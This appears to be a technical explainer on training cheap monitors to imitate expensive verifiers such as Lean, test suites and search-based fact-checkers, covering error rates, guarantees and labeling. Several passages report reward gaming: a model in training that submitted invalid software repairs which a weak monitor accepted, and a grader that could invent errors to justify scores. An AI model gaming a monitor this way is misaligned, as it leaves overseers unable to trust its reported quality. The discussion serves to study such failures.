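# Training cheap monitors to copy expensive verifiers, and which guarantees survive

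## Expensive verifiers and the cheap monitors trained to copy them

Verifying an AI system's output means checking whether it is correct, such as whether a proof holds, a program does its job, or a cited article exists. Some reliable checks are too slow or too expensive to run on every output, so developers often run them on a sample and train a small model to predict their verdicts on the rest. The original check is called the *oracle*, though it may not always be right, and the small model is called the *monitor*. Training a model to reproduce the outputs of a more expensive model or procedure is called *distillation*.

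### Five kinds of oracle

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write proofs that a computer can check. Its core is a small program, the kernel, which checks a proof one inference at a time. *Riemann con leche*, by the Lean developer Breitner (2026), explains that every proof has to pass the kernel before anyone accepts it. The checking is fast. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independent checker accepted the whole proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and another in about 28 minutes on 80.

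Most of the expense comes from translating an argument into Lean. In *Beyond the Library* (2026), a system of AI agents formalized the main theorems of seven research papers. This cost $438 to $4,527 per paper at the language models' list prices. In *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (2026), formalizing one graduate textbook took a week and cost about $100,000. Lean also can't check most of what language models write, such as travel plans or summaries of court cases, because these have no formal statement to check.

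Of the five oracles, Lean comes closest to soundness, the property that whatever a checker accepts is correct, for every possible input. But Breitner reports that bugs found in Lean's kernel and other Lean checkers spiked briefly in 2026, after AI models became good at finding them, and recommends checking each proof with several independently written checkers. A valid proof can also prove the wrong statement, so the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) treats the wording of the theorem and the validity of its proof as separate things to check.

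For software, the usual oracle is a test suite, a collection of small programs that run the code and compare the results with the expected ones. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects, counts a repair as correct if all the designated tests pass. Running the tests requires a container, a sealed copy of the project with all the software it depends on. The containers for those 500 tasks take up 605 GB, and preparing one takes about 90 seconds, according to *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026). Some tests give different results from one run to the next, so *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) reruns each task three times and drops those whose outcomes change. Many projects never build in a container (Sun, Song and colleagues, *SWE-World*, 2026), so this oracle is unavailable for them.

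Test suites can also be wrong. Some are too weak, and strengthening them costs money. *SWE-ABS* (2026) reports that an automated attempt to strengthen one task's tests cost $2.50 and took 18.5 minutes on average, and that the attempt succeeded for 251 of 500 tasks. Other tests are too strict. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of 27.6% of the benchmark, in which at least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject correct solutions. The rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, because the audited problems were chosen for how often models failed them.

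A panel of experts can judge things that no program can. In *Paper2Lean* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026), AI agents translated 20 papers on mathematical optimization into Lean, and four specialists, two per paper, checked whether the Lean statements meant the same as the originals. They found 21 of the 494 statements unfaithful, all of which Lean had accepted. This kind of review does not scale, because checking a million items a day at five minutes each would occupy more than 10,000 experts full time. Even simple judgments can require a lot of labor. PRM800K, a standard collection of short mathematics solutions, needed about 800,000 human labels on single steps, according to *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026).

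A search-based fact-checker splits a response into single factual statements, looks each one up, and has a language model decide whether the results support it. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that SAFE, a widely used pipeline of this type, cost $0.49 and took nearly 29 minutes per response. The paper's own pipeline, BAFE, checks Wikipedia first and searches the web only for statements that Wikipedia does not support. It cost $0.067 and took about 7 minutes per response. BAFE was also more accurate, matching the majority vote of three human annotators on 89% of 786 statements, compared with 84% for SAFE.

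The fifth oracle is a large language model that reasons at length about an item before giving a verdict. It needs only a prompt. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues gave four commercial models 200 written proofs and asked them to label each step as correct or incorrect. Each model labelled every step correctly in 72% to 80% of the proofs. Because the model has to reason afresh about every item, checking an item can take as much computation as writing it did. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* gives an idea of how much computation distillation can save. Its system, Weaver, combines the scores of several model judges. A distilled model with 400 million parameters kept 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy while using up to 99.97% less computation.

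### How developers make a monitor

Developers draw a sample of items, run the oracle on each one and record its verdicts as labels. They then fit a small model that predicts the label from the item. The model gives each new item a score, such as the estimated probability that the oracle would reject it. Finally, developers choose a threshold, the score above which the monitor flags an item. A lower threshold catches more bad items but also flags more good ones.

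In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained a monitor to detect fabricated names, dates and citations. The verifier was Claude 4 Sonnet with web search, which labeled the names and other details in long answers by other language models. The monitor was a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes on the way to each word. The probe runs while the model is writing and adds almost no computation. On answers by Llama-3.3-70B, the simplest probe caught 65% of the fabricated details at a threshold where it wrongly flagged 10% of the genuine ones. A version that also trained small additions to the language model caught 72%.

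Those percentages measure agreement with the oracle, which made errors too. When the researchers planted 904 errors in text from Wikipedia, the oracle found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the details they had not changed. A human annotator who checked 50 of the oracle's labels agreed with 84% of them.

The monitor can use different input from the oracle. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had a language model write each proof in prose and in Lean side by side, and used Lean to label the steps. They then trained a small model on 10,264 labeled proofs to predict the labels from the prose alone. This model can label the steps of a proof that nobody has translated into Lean, but without Lean's certainty. It labeled every step correctly in about 75% of the 200 test proofs.

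### Misses, false alarms and the base rate

In an invented example, a service gives 1,000,000 answers a day, and 2% of them, or 20,000, contain a fabricated reference. This share of bad answers is the *base rate*. The service's search-based oracle costs $0.10 per answer, which is between the prices of BAFE and SAFE, and its monitor costs $0.0001 per answer. Checking every answer would cost $100,000 a day with the oracle and $100 with the monitor.

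The monitor can make two kinds of error. A *miss* is a bad item that it passes, and a *false alarm* is a good item that it flags. Each day, the monitor misses 6,000 bad answers and raises 4,000 false alarms.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a fabricated reference | 14,000 | 6,000 (misses) | 20,000 |
| Good answers | 4,000 (false alarms) | 976,000 | 980,000 |
| Total | 18,000 | 982,000 | 1,000,000 |

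Of the 18,000 flags, 14,000 (78%) are correct, and the monitor catches 70% of the bad answers. If the service withholds everything flagged, the share of bad answers reaching users falls from 2% to about 0.6%, which is still 6,000 a day. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because the monitor scores 99%, barely above the 98% that a monitor would score if it never flagged anything.

The 78% depends on the base rate of bad answers as well as on the monitor. Suppose the service improves until only 0.2% of its answers are bad. If the monitor still catches 70% of them and still flags 0.4% of the good answers, it will raise about 1,400 correct flags and 4,100 false alarms a day, so only a quarter of its flags will be right.

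The monitor in the example is also better than some published ones. The better probe from Obeso and colleagues catches 72% of bad items and flags 10% of good ones. With that probe, the service would get 98,000 false alarms a day, and about one flag in eight would be right. The comparison is rough, because their rates apply to single names and dates, while the example counts whole answers.

The term "false positive" has opposite meanings in work on detection and work on reward. In detection, the positive is usually the bad thing. Obeso and colleagues count a fabricated detail as a positive, so a false positive is a false alarm. Work on reward usually counts success as the positive. Sun and colleagues trained a language model to predict whether a software repair would pass its tests, without running them. Their false positives are misses, where the model accepts a repair that fails. Zhao and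 colleagues also count success as the positive in their fact-checking work, so their "false negatives" are true statements that the checker rejects.

"Precision" and "recall" change meaning in the same way. Sun and colleagues report a precision of 78% and a recall of 81% for their larger model, which means that 22% of the repairs it accepted failed the tests (misses) and that it rejected 19% of the good ones (false alarms).

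### Four uses of a monitor

The most direct use is to screen live outputs. The monitor scores each answer, and the service blocks or double-checks the ones it flags. Obeso and colleagues tried a strict form of this on short factual questions. They stopped the model as soon as the probe's score crossed a threshold and had it decline to answer. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 28% to 50%, but the share of questions it attempted fell from 76% to 19%.

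A monitor can also score several answers to the same request, so that the system delivers the one with the best score. With eight candidate repairs per bug, Sun and colleagues raised the share of bugs fixed on SWE-bench Verified from 55.0% to 68.2%. They describe the monitor's input as including the known correct repair, which no live service would have, so the gain in practice could well be smaller.

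The third use of a monitor is to replace the oracle as the source of reward in training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, receives a score for each, and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A monitor that is good at choosing among candidates may still be a poor source of these scores. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui et al., 2025) compared two monitors that improved the choice among software repairs by 4.7% and 4.5%. When used as a source of reward, the first led to steady improvement, but the second made training unstable until it collapsed. The second was worse at separating good attempts from bad ones across the whole range, and its scores were a poorer guide to the actual chance of success. These weaknesses matter more in training because every score affects what the model learns, while choosing depends only on which candidate scores highest.

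Finally, a monitor can estimate how often something goes wrong. Zhao and colleagues used BAFE, a cheaper pipeline rather than a trained monitor, and found that the share of supported statements in AI-written biographies fell from 94.5% at around 100 words to 90.5% at around 500. Errors on single items matter less here because misses and false alarms partly cancel out. In the invented service, the monitor flags 1.8% of answers, close to the true 2%, even though it misjudges 10,000 answers.

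These uses need different handling in the later steps, from measuring a monitor's errors to auditing it, because only some of them put pressure on the monitor. Counting bad answers does not change them, and neither does screening, unless whoever produces the answers learns what gets through and adapts. Choosing the best-scoring of several candidates favors good answers but also bad ones that the monitor happens to overrate. Training adds much more pressure, since the model moves toward whatever earns a high score. This can end in overoptimization, where the monitor's score keeps rising after real quality has stopped improving. Sun and colleagues saw a similar problem with a weaker version of their monitor, which gave its verdict without reasoning first. After about 20 training steps, the model in training began to submit short, invalid repairs, and the monitor accepted them as correct.

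## Deciding which guarantee the monitor has to keep

A guarantee for a monitor limits how often, and on which items, its verdicts can be wrong. Developers have to choose a guarantee before they collect labels, because different guarantees need different data, and some can't be achieved with any number of labels.

### Six kinds of guarantee

Let T(x) be the truth about an item x, O(x) the oracle's verdict on it, and M(x) the monitor's verdict. Each equals 1 for bad and 0 for good. Most guarantees also involve a distribution D of items, such as all the answers a service gives in a week. Pr is the probability for an item drawn at random from D.

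| Guarantee | In symbols | The monitor in the invented service |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness for every input | If M(x) = 0, then T(x) = 0, for all x | Fails 6,000 times a day |
| Limit on the average error | Pr[M(x) ≠ T(x)] ≤ ε | 1% |
| Limit on the miss rate among bad items | Pr[M(x) = 0, given T(x) = 1] ≤ β | 30% |
| One-sided promise | No misses and a limit on false alarms, or the reverse | Fails both ways |
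| Accurate overall rate | The estimate is within ε of Pr[T(x) = 1] | Estimates 1.8%, when the truth is 2% |
| Limit on total loss over time | The cost of all errors so far ≤ B | 10,000 errors a day, with no limit on the total |

A monitor that flags everything is sound, because it never passes a bad item, but it is useless. A one-sided guarantee therefore also limits the other kind of error. For example, it might require no misses and a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

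A limit on the average error can still allow a high miss rate when bad items are rare. If a fraction π of all items is bad, the missed items are a fraction π times the miss rate of the total, so an average error of at most ε only limits the miss rate to ε/π. In the invented service, 2% of answers are bad, so a monitor with an average error of 1% could miss half of them. To keep the miss rate below 5% in this way, the service would need an average error below 0.1%.

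An overall rate can be accurate even when individual verdicts are not. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched several databases for 111 million references from scientific papers. Some real references never match because the databases don't list them or the software misreads them, so the researchers took the share of unmatched references before language models were widely used as a baseline and counted only the rise above it. They estimated that four collections of papers gained 146,932 invented references in 2025, without judging any single reference. The estimate depends on ordinary matching errors staying at their old rate.

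A limit on total loss can hold without assuming that the inputs come from a fixed distribution. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies a monitor that checks chains of reasoning one at a time and learns after each one where the first mistake was. The chains can come in any order, even from a model that reacts to the monitor's earlier verdicts. The paper works out the smallest total number of errors the monitor can achieve under a fixed limit on misses. Setting that limit to zero can cause many false alarms, and in some cases allowing one more miss removes an arbitrarily large number of them. But the feedback has to come from the oracle, so using this method on every answer would cost the invented service the full $100,000 a day.

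### Why examples cannot transfer soundness

Suppose developers label some items with an oracle O, and training turns these labels into a monitor M. Pick any item z that they did not label. Now imagine a second oracle, O′, which gives the same verdicts as O on everything except z, where it gives the opposite verdict. Labeling the same items with O′ produces exactly the same labels, so training produces the same monitor. (If training involves chance, each possible monitor is equally likely in both cases.)

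One of the two oracles rejects z, so if M passes z, it is not a sound copy of that oracle. The same goes for every other unlabeled item, so a monitor is certain to be sound, whichever oracle supplied the labels, only if it flags everything outside the labeled sample. More labels don't change this as long as some possible items remain unlabeled. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) uses a similar argument about what can be learned from the records of a training run.

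A real pair of such oracles appeared in July 2026. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, and Lean's kernel accepted it. The kernel skipped a check in certain type definitions, which made it possible to prove a contradiction. Lean's front end, which translates what users write into input for the kernel, makes this check, so the bug only affected proofs that bypassed the front end. The faulty and repaired kernels should therefore agree on proofs written in the ordinary way, and a monitor trained on millions of those proofs would be the same whichever kernel labeled them.

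A proof checker is sound because it allows only steps that follow fixed rules, and those rules never lead from true statements to a false one. People can therefore show that it is sound even on inputs nobody has tried by reasoning about the program itself. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes con-leche, a kernel with a proof that everything it accepts has a model in set theory, which rules out contradictions. The proof assumes that set theory is consistent, and bugs in the software that compiles and runs con-leche could still cause errors. The kernel's verdicts contain none of this reasoning, so a monitor trained on them learns which features of a proof tend to go with acceptance. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained a monitor on labels from Lean, and it mislabeled a quarter of its test proofs.

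One objection is that real oracles are more regular than the invented O′, so developers could rule O′ out by assumption. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) derives a guarantee under the assumption that the correct verifier is one of N known candidates. A candidate with an average error above ε matches m randomly sampled labels with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. The chance that any such candidate matches them all is therefore at most N(1 − ε)^m, which falls below δ once m reaches (ln N + ln(1/δ))/ε. With a million candidates, about 1,700 labels are enough for 95% confidence that any candidate matching them all has an average error of at most 1%.

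Never accepting faulty reasoning takes far more data. The researchers' method keeps every candidate that fits the examples and accepts a new chain of reasoning only if all of them accept it. If the correct verifier is one of the original candidates, it is always kept, so no faulty chain gets through. Otherwise, the method can accept faulty reasoning. The method also rejects correct chains until enough examples have eliminated the candidates that wrongly reject them, and the number of examples needed grows with the number of candidates, N, instead of its logarithm. For a million candidates, their formula gives about 69 million examples to keep wrongful rejections at 1%. Even a neural network with 100 one-bit weights can represent up to about 10^30 candidates.

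### Agreement with the oracle and agreement with the truth

Training and testing usually compare the monitor with the oracle, while users care about the truth. The two are connected by a simple inequality:

Pr[M(x) ≠ T(x)] ≤ Pr[M(x) ≠ O(x)] + Pr[O(x) ≠ T(x)]

The monitor can be wrong only when it disagrees with the oracle or the oracle is wrong, so its error rate is at most the sum of the disagreement rate and the oracle's error rate. For example, if a monitor disagrees with its oracle on 1% of items and the oracle is wrong on 0.5%, the monitor is wrong on at most 1.5%. The true figure can be lower, because with only two possible verdicts, a monitor that disagrees with a wrong oracle is right.

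The inequality gives little assurance that a monitor will catch rare faults. Suppose the oracle in the invented service is always right and the monitor passes every answer. The inequality correctly limits the monitor's error to 2%, but the monitor misses all 20,000 bad answers.

Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, separates the monitor that passes everything from the service's actual one better than raw agreement does. It is (a − c)/(1 − c), where a is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected if each side gave its verdicts at random, at its usual rates. The monitor that passes everything scores 0, and the actual one scores about 0.73. Human graders show the same gap between raw agreement and agreement beyond chance. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians graded answers by language models.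 They agreed often on two small models whose answers were mostly wrong, but their agreement beyond chance was lower.

For rare faults, developers can apply the same reasoning to the bad items alone. The monitor's misses consist of bad items that the oracle would have caught and bad items that the oracle would have passed too. The miss rate is therefore at most

(share of bad items the oracle catches) × (monitor's miss rate on those) + (oracle's own miss rate)

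The oracle that Obeso and colleagues used to train their probes found 80.6% of planted errors, and the better probe missed 28% of the details the oracle flagged. If both figures applied to the same answers, the probe could miss up to 42% of the real fabrications (the 19.4% the oracle missed, plus 28% of the 80.6% it found).

### What each oracle certifies

When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, but the statement may not mean what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that accidentally allows all three numbers to be zero. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, although it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A statement that is true but too weak is harder to notice, because it can be proved, whereas a false one can't be proved in a sound system. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives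 a Lean version of the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set reaches a maximum. This version is trivially true and has nothing to do with the theorem, yet current translation systems accept it as valid output.

Such mistranslations can be common. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent translate 227 textbook statements into Lean. Lean compiled 87.2% of them, but two language models acting as judges accepted only 57.7% as faithful. Human reviewers confirmed 54 of the judges' 67 rejections. The judges' errors mattered more when the translator was better. GPT-5.2, one of the judges, rejected 54 translations by two newer models, but a closer review by other models found real errors in only 4 of those. Any oracle's rejections, like a monitor's flags, become less reliable as faults become rarer.

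A Lean file can also prove a theorem other than the one needed. Xena counts about 38 papers, of the 290 that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, whose code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. For the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean and Mathlib communities used two independent tools to confirm that the theorem proved was exactly the statement experts had already vetted.

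Lean's verdict on a formal proof is even weaker evidence about a proof in prose. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the translating model can change the argument to get it accepted. A correct prose step can also be mistranslated. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 check 47 proofs that their pipeline had labeled incorrect. The model wasn't shown the labels, and it found no error in 20 of the proofs. After the researchers removed the types of failure that mostly came from the Lean code, the model still judged 13 of 30 flagged steps to be sound in each of the two largest remaining types.

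A test suite certifies only that the code gives the expected results on the inputs tested.

A panel certifies what its members think, and they often disagree. The three reviewers in Zhang and colleagues' study agreed on 75.9% to 91.1% of cases, depending on the pair. In one case, two rejected a translation and the third accepted it because they differed over whether a property counts as stated when Lean supplies it automatically. More careful reading would not settle this, since the reviewers were applying different standards. In *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026), radiologists' agreement on airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lungs on an X-ray) had a kappa of only 0.48. Such disagreement limits how often any monitor can agree with an expert. If a third of experts would reject an item, even the best fixed verdict on it disagrees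 with a randomly chosen expert a third of the time.

A reference that a search pipeline can't find may still exist somewhere the pipeline didn't search. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five reference checkers on 104 references, 33 of them fabricated or otherwise faulty. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones. HalluCiteChecker flagged only 20 good references but caught just 18 faulty ones. The checkers' mistakes came partly from limited databases and partly from errors in reading references from PDF files.

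Other pipelines do better, but not well enough to treat their verdicts as the truth. In a validation check, *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) found that 88% of the references its pipeline labeled fabricated were in fact fabricated. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) used a language model with web search to recheck 75 references that had been labeled fabricated, and 8 turned out to be real. Even a low rate of such errors matters when most items are good. If the hypothetical service's oracle caught every bad answer but wrongly rejected 1% of the good ones, it would reject 9,800 good answers a day along with the 20,000 bad ones, and about a third of its "fabricated" labels would be wrong. Even when a pipeline correctly finds that an article exists, the article may not support the claim it is cited for.

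A large reasoning model's only guarantee is its track record on similar items. Asking several models helps less if they make the same mistakes. All four commercial models that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested disagreed with the reference labels on the same 26 of 200 proofs. Some of those labels may be wrong, and the models' agreement doesn't show which ones.

### Writing the guarantee down before buying labels

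Before paying for labels, developers should write down five things: the use, the guarantee, the distribution, the tolerated rate and the confidence.

The guarantee a monitor has to keep depends largely on its use. A monitor that screens answers needs limits on both misses and false alarms, while one that counts faults only needs an accurate overall rate. If even one miss is unacceptable, a learned monitor can't be the last check. The guarantee also depends on whether whoever produces the items might try to get bad ones through. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, recommends stricter checks for possibly malicious proofs than for honest ones, and counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. Balcan and colleagues (2025) point out that a model that keeps revising its reasoning until the monitor accepts it can also produce reasoning outside the distribution on which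 developers measured the monitor's error.

Developers should state whether the guarantee concerns the oracle's verdicts or the truth. If it concerns the truth, they also need an estimate of the oracle's errors. They should specify which period, languages and kinds of request the distribution covers, and whether an item is a whole answer or a single reference.

Developers should base the tolerated rate on the harm that errors do. If a service produces 20,000 bad answers a day and can accept 1,000 of them reaching users, its monitor can miss at most 5%. Developers should set the confidence level by how sure they want to be that an unlucky sample has not misled them. At 95% confidence, the method gives a false limit at most one time in 20.

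These choices affect how many labels to buy. In the invented service, 1,000 random answers cost $100 to label and contain only about 20 bad ones. Developers can roughly estimate the base rate from that sample but can learn little about the miss rate. Finding about 300 bad answers by random sampling takes 15,000 labels and costs $1,500. If developers choose the guarantee after seeing the results, they may pick whichever one happened to look best in that sample, and the stated confidence no longer holds.

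The invented service might write: "The monitor screens answers before users see them. With 95% confidence, it passes at most 35% of the English answers given in one week that the search-based oracle would reject." If the oracle would reject 20,000 answers a day, up to 7,000 of them could reach users, along with any bad answers the oracle would miss.

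## Getting labels from the oracle

After choosing a guarantee, developers must decide which items the oracle will label and how many. They must also choose whether it labels whole answers or parts of them, and whether the labels are verdicts or scores.

### Which items to label

The simplest method is to label items at random. The sample then resembles the stream the monitor will check, but few of the labels go to bad items. In the invented service, finding one bad answer this way costs $5 on average. Labeling only flagged answers, 78% of which are bad, lowers that to about 13 cents, but the monitor already catches those answers. Only 0.6% of the answers it passes are bad, so finding one of these by labeling passed answers at random costs about $16.

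Sometimes another check that takes little compute can find the monitor's misses. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used one to collect PRM800K, a set of human labels on steps of mathematics solutions. Every problem had a known final answer, so a program could identify solutions with wrong final answers. They mostly gave labelers the wrong solutions that their current monitor rated highest, because the monitor had to be mistaken about at least one step in each.

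To measure the benefit, they ran a smaller experiment in which a large monitor, instead of people, supplied the labels. A small monitor scored 1,000 solutions per problem and selected a subset, most of which were convincing but wrong. Training on this subset was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as training on random solutions. The advantage seemed to shrink in the largest run, perhaps because taking 200 of the 1,000 solutions left little variety. They also tried retraining the small monitor as labels came in, but this was unstable and brought no improvement.

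Selecting items this way changes the mix of labels. In the first phase of PRM800K, before the researchers started looking for convincing errors, 85.1% of the labeled solutions ended in the correct answer, compared with 13.2% in the second phase.

A sample selected like this can't show how often the monitor fails on the real stream. If the invented service labeled only flagged answers, it would measure a miss rate of zero, because the monitor passed none of those answers. Developers can correct for uneven sampling by weighting the items, but only if every item had some chance of being selected and they know what that chance was.

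Developers should therefore set aside a random sample first. They keep this *calibration set* out of training and use it to set the threshold and bound the monitor's errors. They also shouldn't use the monitor's errors on this set to decide what to label next, because the monitor would then improve more on the calibration set than on the stream.

The number of training labels a monitor needs depends on the task. In *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that 10,000 labeled steps worked about as well as 40,000, but half of the steps in their data were wrong. To get 5,000 bad answers, as many as in the smaller set, the invented service would have to label 250,000 randomly sampled answers, which would cost $25,000.

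### Whole answers or parts, verdicts or scores

A verdict on a whole answer doesn't show where the error is. Lightman and colleagues used their large monitor to label the same solutions both step by step and as a whole. Monitors trained on the step labels were better at picking correct solutions, regardless of the amount of data. Their explanation is that most solutions to hard problems contain an error somewhere, so learning that one is wrong provides little information.

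Labeling steps need not take much more work than labeling whole solutions. The labelers stopped at the first mistake, which they would have had to find anyway to reject the solution. Labels can also cover less than a step. For example, Obeso and colleagues used web search to label individual names, dates and citations.

If the guarantee concerns whole answers, developers have to combine the scores for the parts. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the probabilities that each step was correct. If every step scores 98%, a ten-step solution gets about 82% and a thirty-step one about 55%, so a single threshold is stricter for long answers than for short ones.

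Unlike a yes-or-no verdict, a score can record partial credit and doubt. PRM800K's labelers could mark an ambiguous step as neutral, and the researchers decided later whether to count neutral steps as good.

Another way to score a step is to have a language model finish the solution several times from that point and count how often it reaches the right answer. This needs no human labelers, but a model can recover from a wrong step or fail after a sound one, so the labels can be wrong. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) uses this kind of labeling for steps in writing software tests, and reports that researchers checked 450 step labels by hand and corrected 46.

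### Labels from a proof checker

To label prose proofs with Lean, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues started with about 17,800 theorem statements already written in Lean. For each one, a Claude model wrote a single proof attempt in which every step had a sentence of prose and matching Lean code. The researchers wanted to keep the model's genuine errors, so they gave it no output from Lean, which might have led it to repair its mistakes or give up. They never asked it to make mistakes on purpose.

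Lean then checked the code. The researchers labeled every step before the first failure as correct, and the failing step and all later ones as incorrect. But code can fail even when the mathematics is right. In one attempt, the model relied on the fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ, and Lean rejected the step because the code used a library theorem in a form that the installed version did not accept.

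A second model call therefore used Lean's error message to classify the failure. If the problem was only syntax, the model could try one repair, which counted only if the proof then compiled. If the mathematics was wrong or incomplete, the model recorded the type of error. It also discarded attempts whose prose and code described different mathematics. The labels thus depend on a language model's judgment as well as on Lean.

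In the researchers' audit, Claude Opus 5 found no error in many of the proofs labeled incorrect, but it disputed only 1 of 52 labeled correct. Most of the wrong labels came from four types of failure in the Lean code, such as misapplied library theorems. For these types, Claude judged 77% to 93% of the flagged steps sound. The researchers removed all proofs with these failures, about a third of those labeled incorrect, which left 10,634 proofs with 152,005 labeled steps.

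Many labels are probably still wrong. The two largest remaining error types, unjustified assumptions and invalid inequality bounds, account for about half of the incorrect proofs, and the judge considered 43% of the flagged steps in those proofs sound. Even if all the other types were labeled perfectly, roughly a fifth of the proofs labeled incorrect would have a sound step marked as their first error. This estimate relies on small samples and a single AI judge.

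*LeanSide* (2026) reports errors in the same direction from a system that checks prose proofs through Lean. Of 56 proofs that human experts considered fully correct, the system marked 11 as containing an error and another 4 as incomplete.

A monitor can also learn to rely on accidental clues to the labels. In Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues' data, 75% of the proofs from one large source contained an error, compared with 6% from the other. A monitor that recognized only the source could judge about 85% of the proofs correctly. To prevent this, the researchers repeated examples of the rarer verdict within each source until the two verdicts were equally common. They also removed incorrect proofs in which the failing step contained words that revealed the error, such as "unjustified".

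After training on these labels, a model with 4 billion parameters labeled every step correctly in 74.7% of test proofs, up from 48.2%. The same model reached 60.3% after equally long training on PRM800K's human labels. The test proofs came from the same pipeline as the training data, so the test favors a monitor that has learned the pipeline's conventions and mistakes. But the Lean-trained monitor also did better on olympiad proofs graded by people. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on good proofs and its accuracy on bad ones, was 66.4%, compared with 57.0% for the monitor trained on PRM800K.

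On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error in a solution, the Lean-trained monitor scored 74.9, compared with 74.3 for the untrained model and 83.0 for the monitor trained on PRM800K. ProcessBench's short solutions resemble those in PRM800K. ProcessBench also counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity, while the Lean-based labels mark any unjustified step. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think this difference explains most of the gap, but they haven't tested it directly.

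The benefit for choosing among proofs was small. When the Lean-trained monitor picked one of 16 attempts at an olympiad problem, it chose a correct proof 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice. The monitor trained on PRM800K reached 33.2%. It accepted about 79% of all proofs, although only 30% were correct.

These comparisons don't show how much of the improvement is due to Lean, because the two training sets also contain different kinds of text and the researchers did not label the same proofs with a language model alone.

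Kamoi and colleagues avoided matching prose to code by labeling solutions that were already in a formal language. Their method, FoVer, uses Isabelle, a proof checker similar to Lean, and Z3, which determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. To check a step, Z3 looks for a case in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. If no such case exists, the step is valid. For example, B follows from "A" and "A implies B", but C does not. FoVer checks each logic step separately, so a valid step after an error still counts as correct.

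The resulting labels are accurate, but the monitor then has to apply what it learned from them to prose, which worked fairly well. Kamoi and colleagues measured how often a monitor ranks a random correct step above a random incorrect one. On ProcessBench, this rate rose from 67.4% to 77.3% for a monitor based on Llama 3.1 8B, and from 75.9% to 85.8% for one based on Qwen 2.5 7B.

The benefit varied on less similar tasks, such as word sorting. When the Llama-based monitor chose among seven answers, average accuracy rose from 74.0% to 80.0%, compared with 77.2% for the better of two existing monitors trained on automatic labels. With Qwen, accuracy rose only from 69.7% to 70.7%.

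The monitors also learned standards that can be too strict for prose. In one example, a solution rounded 5.444… to 5.44 in an intermediate step. The rounding did not affect the answer, but the FoVer monitor scored the step 0.68, while the untrained model scored it 1.00.

### Labels from experts

Human labelers also need checking. Before the main phase of PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues gave each labeler 30 test questions and admitted only labelers who agreed with the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time. They then mixed further test questions into the work and removed labelers whose quality fell too low. The researchers showed labelers the correct final answer but not a reference solution, to avoid biasing them toward one method.

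For long proofs, the labelers have to be mathematicians. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to grade proofs as experts do. The experts gave 1 to a complete proof, 0.5 to one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to a fundamentally flawed one. The model wrote a criticism of each proof and predicted the expert's score. Its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s was the expert's score and s′ the model's prediction, as long as it used the required format.

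This reward depends only on the score, so a model could give a flawed proof the right score, invent an error to justify it, and still receive the full reward. To discourage this, the experts also graded a sample of the model's criticisms, and the researchers trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those grades. They then multiplied the first model's reward by the meta-verifier's grade. The average quality of the criticisms, as graded by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. The true improvement in quality may be smaller, because the model was trained to get high grades from the meta-verifier.

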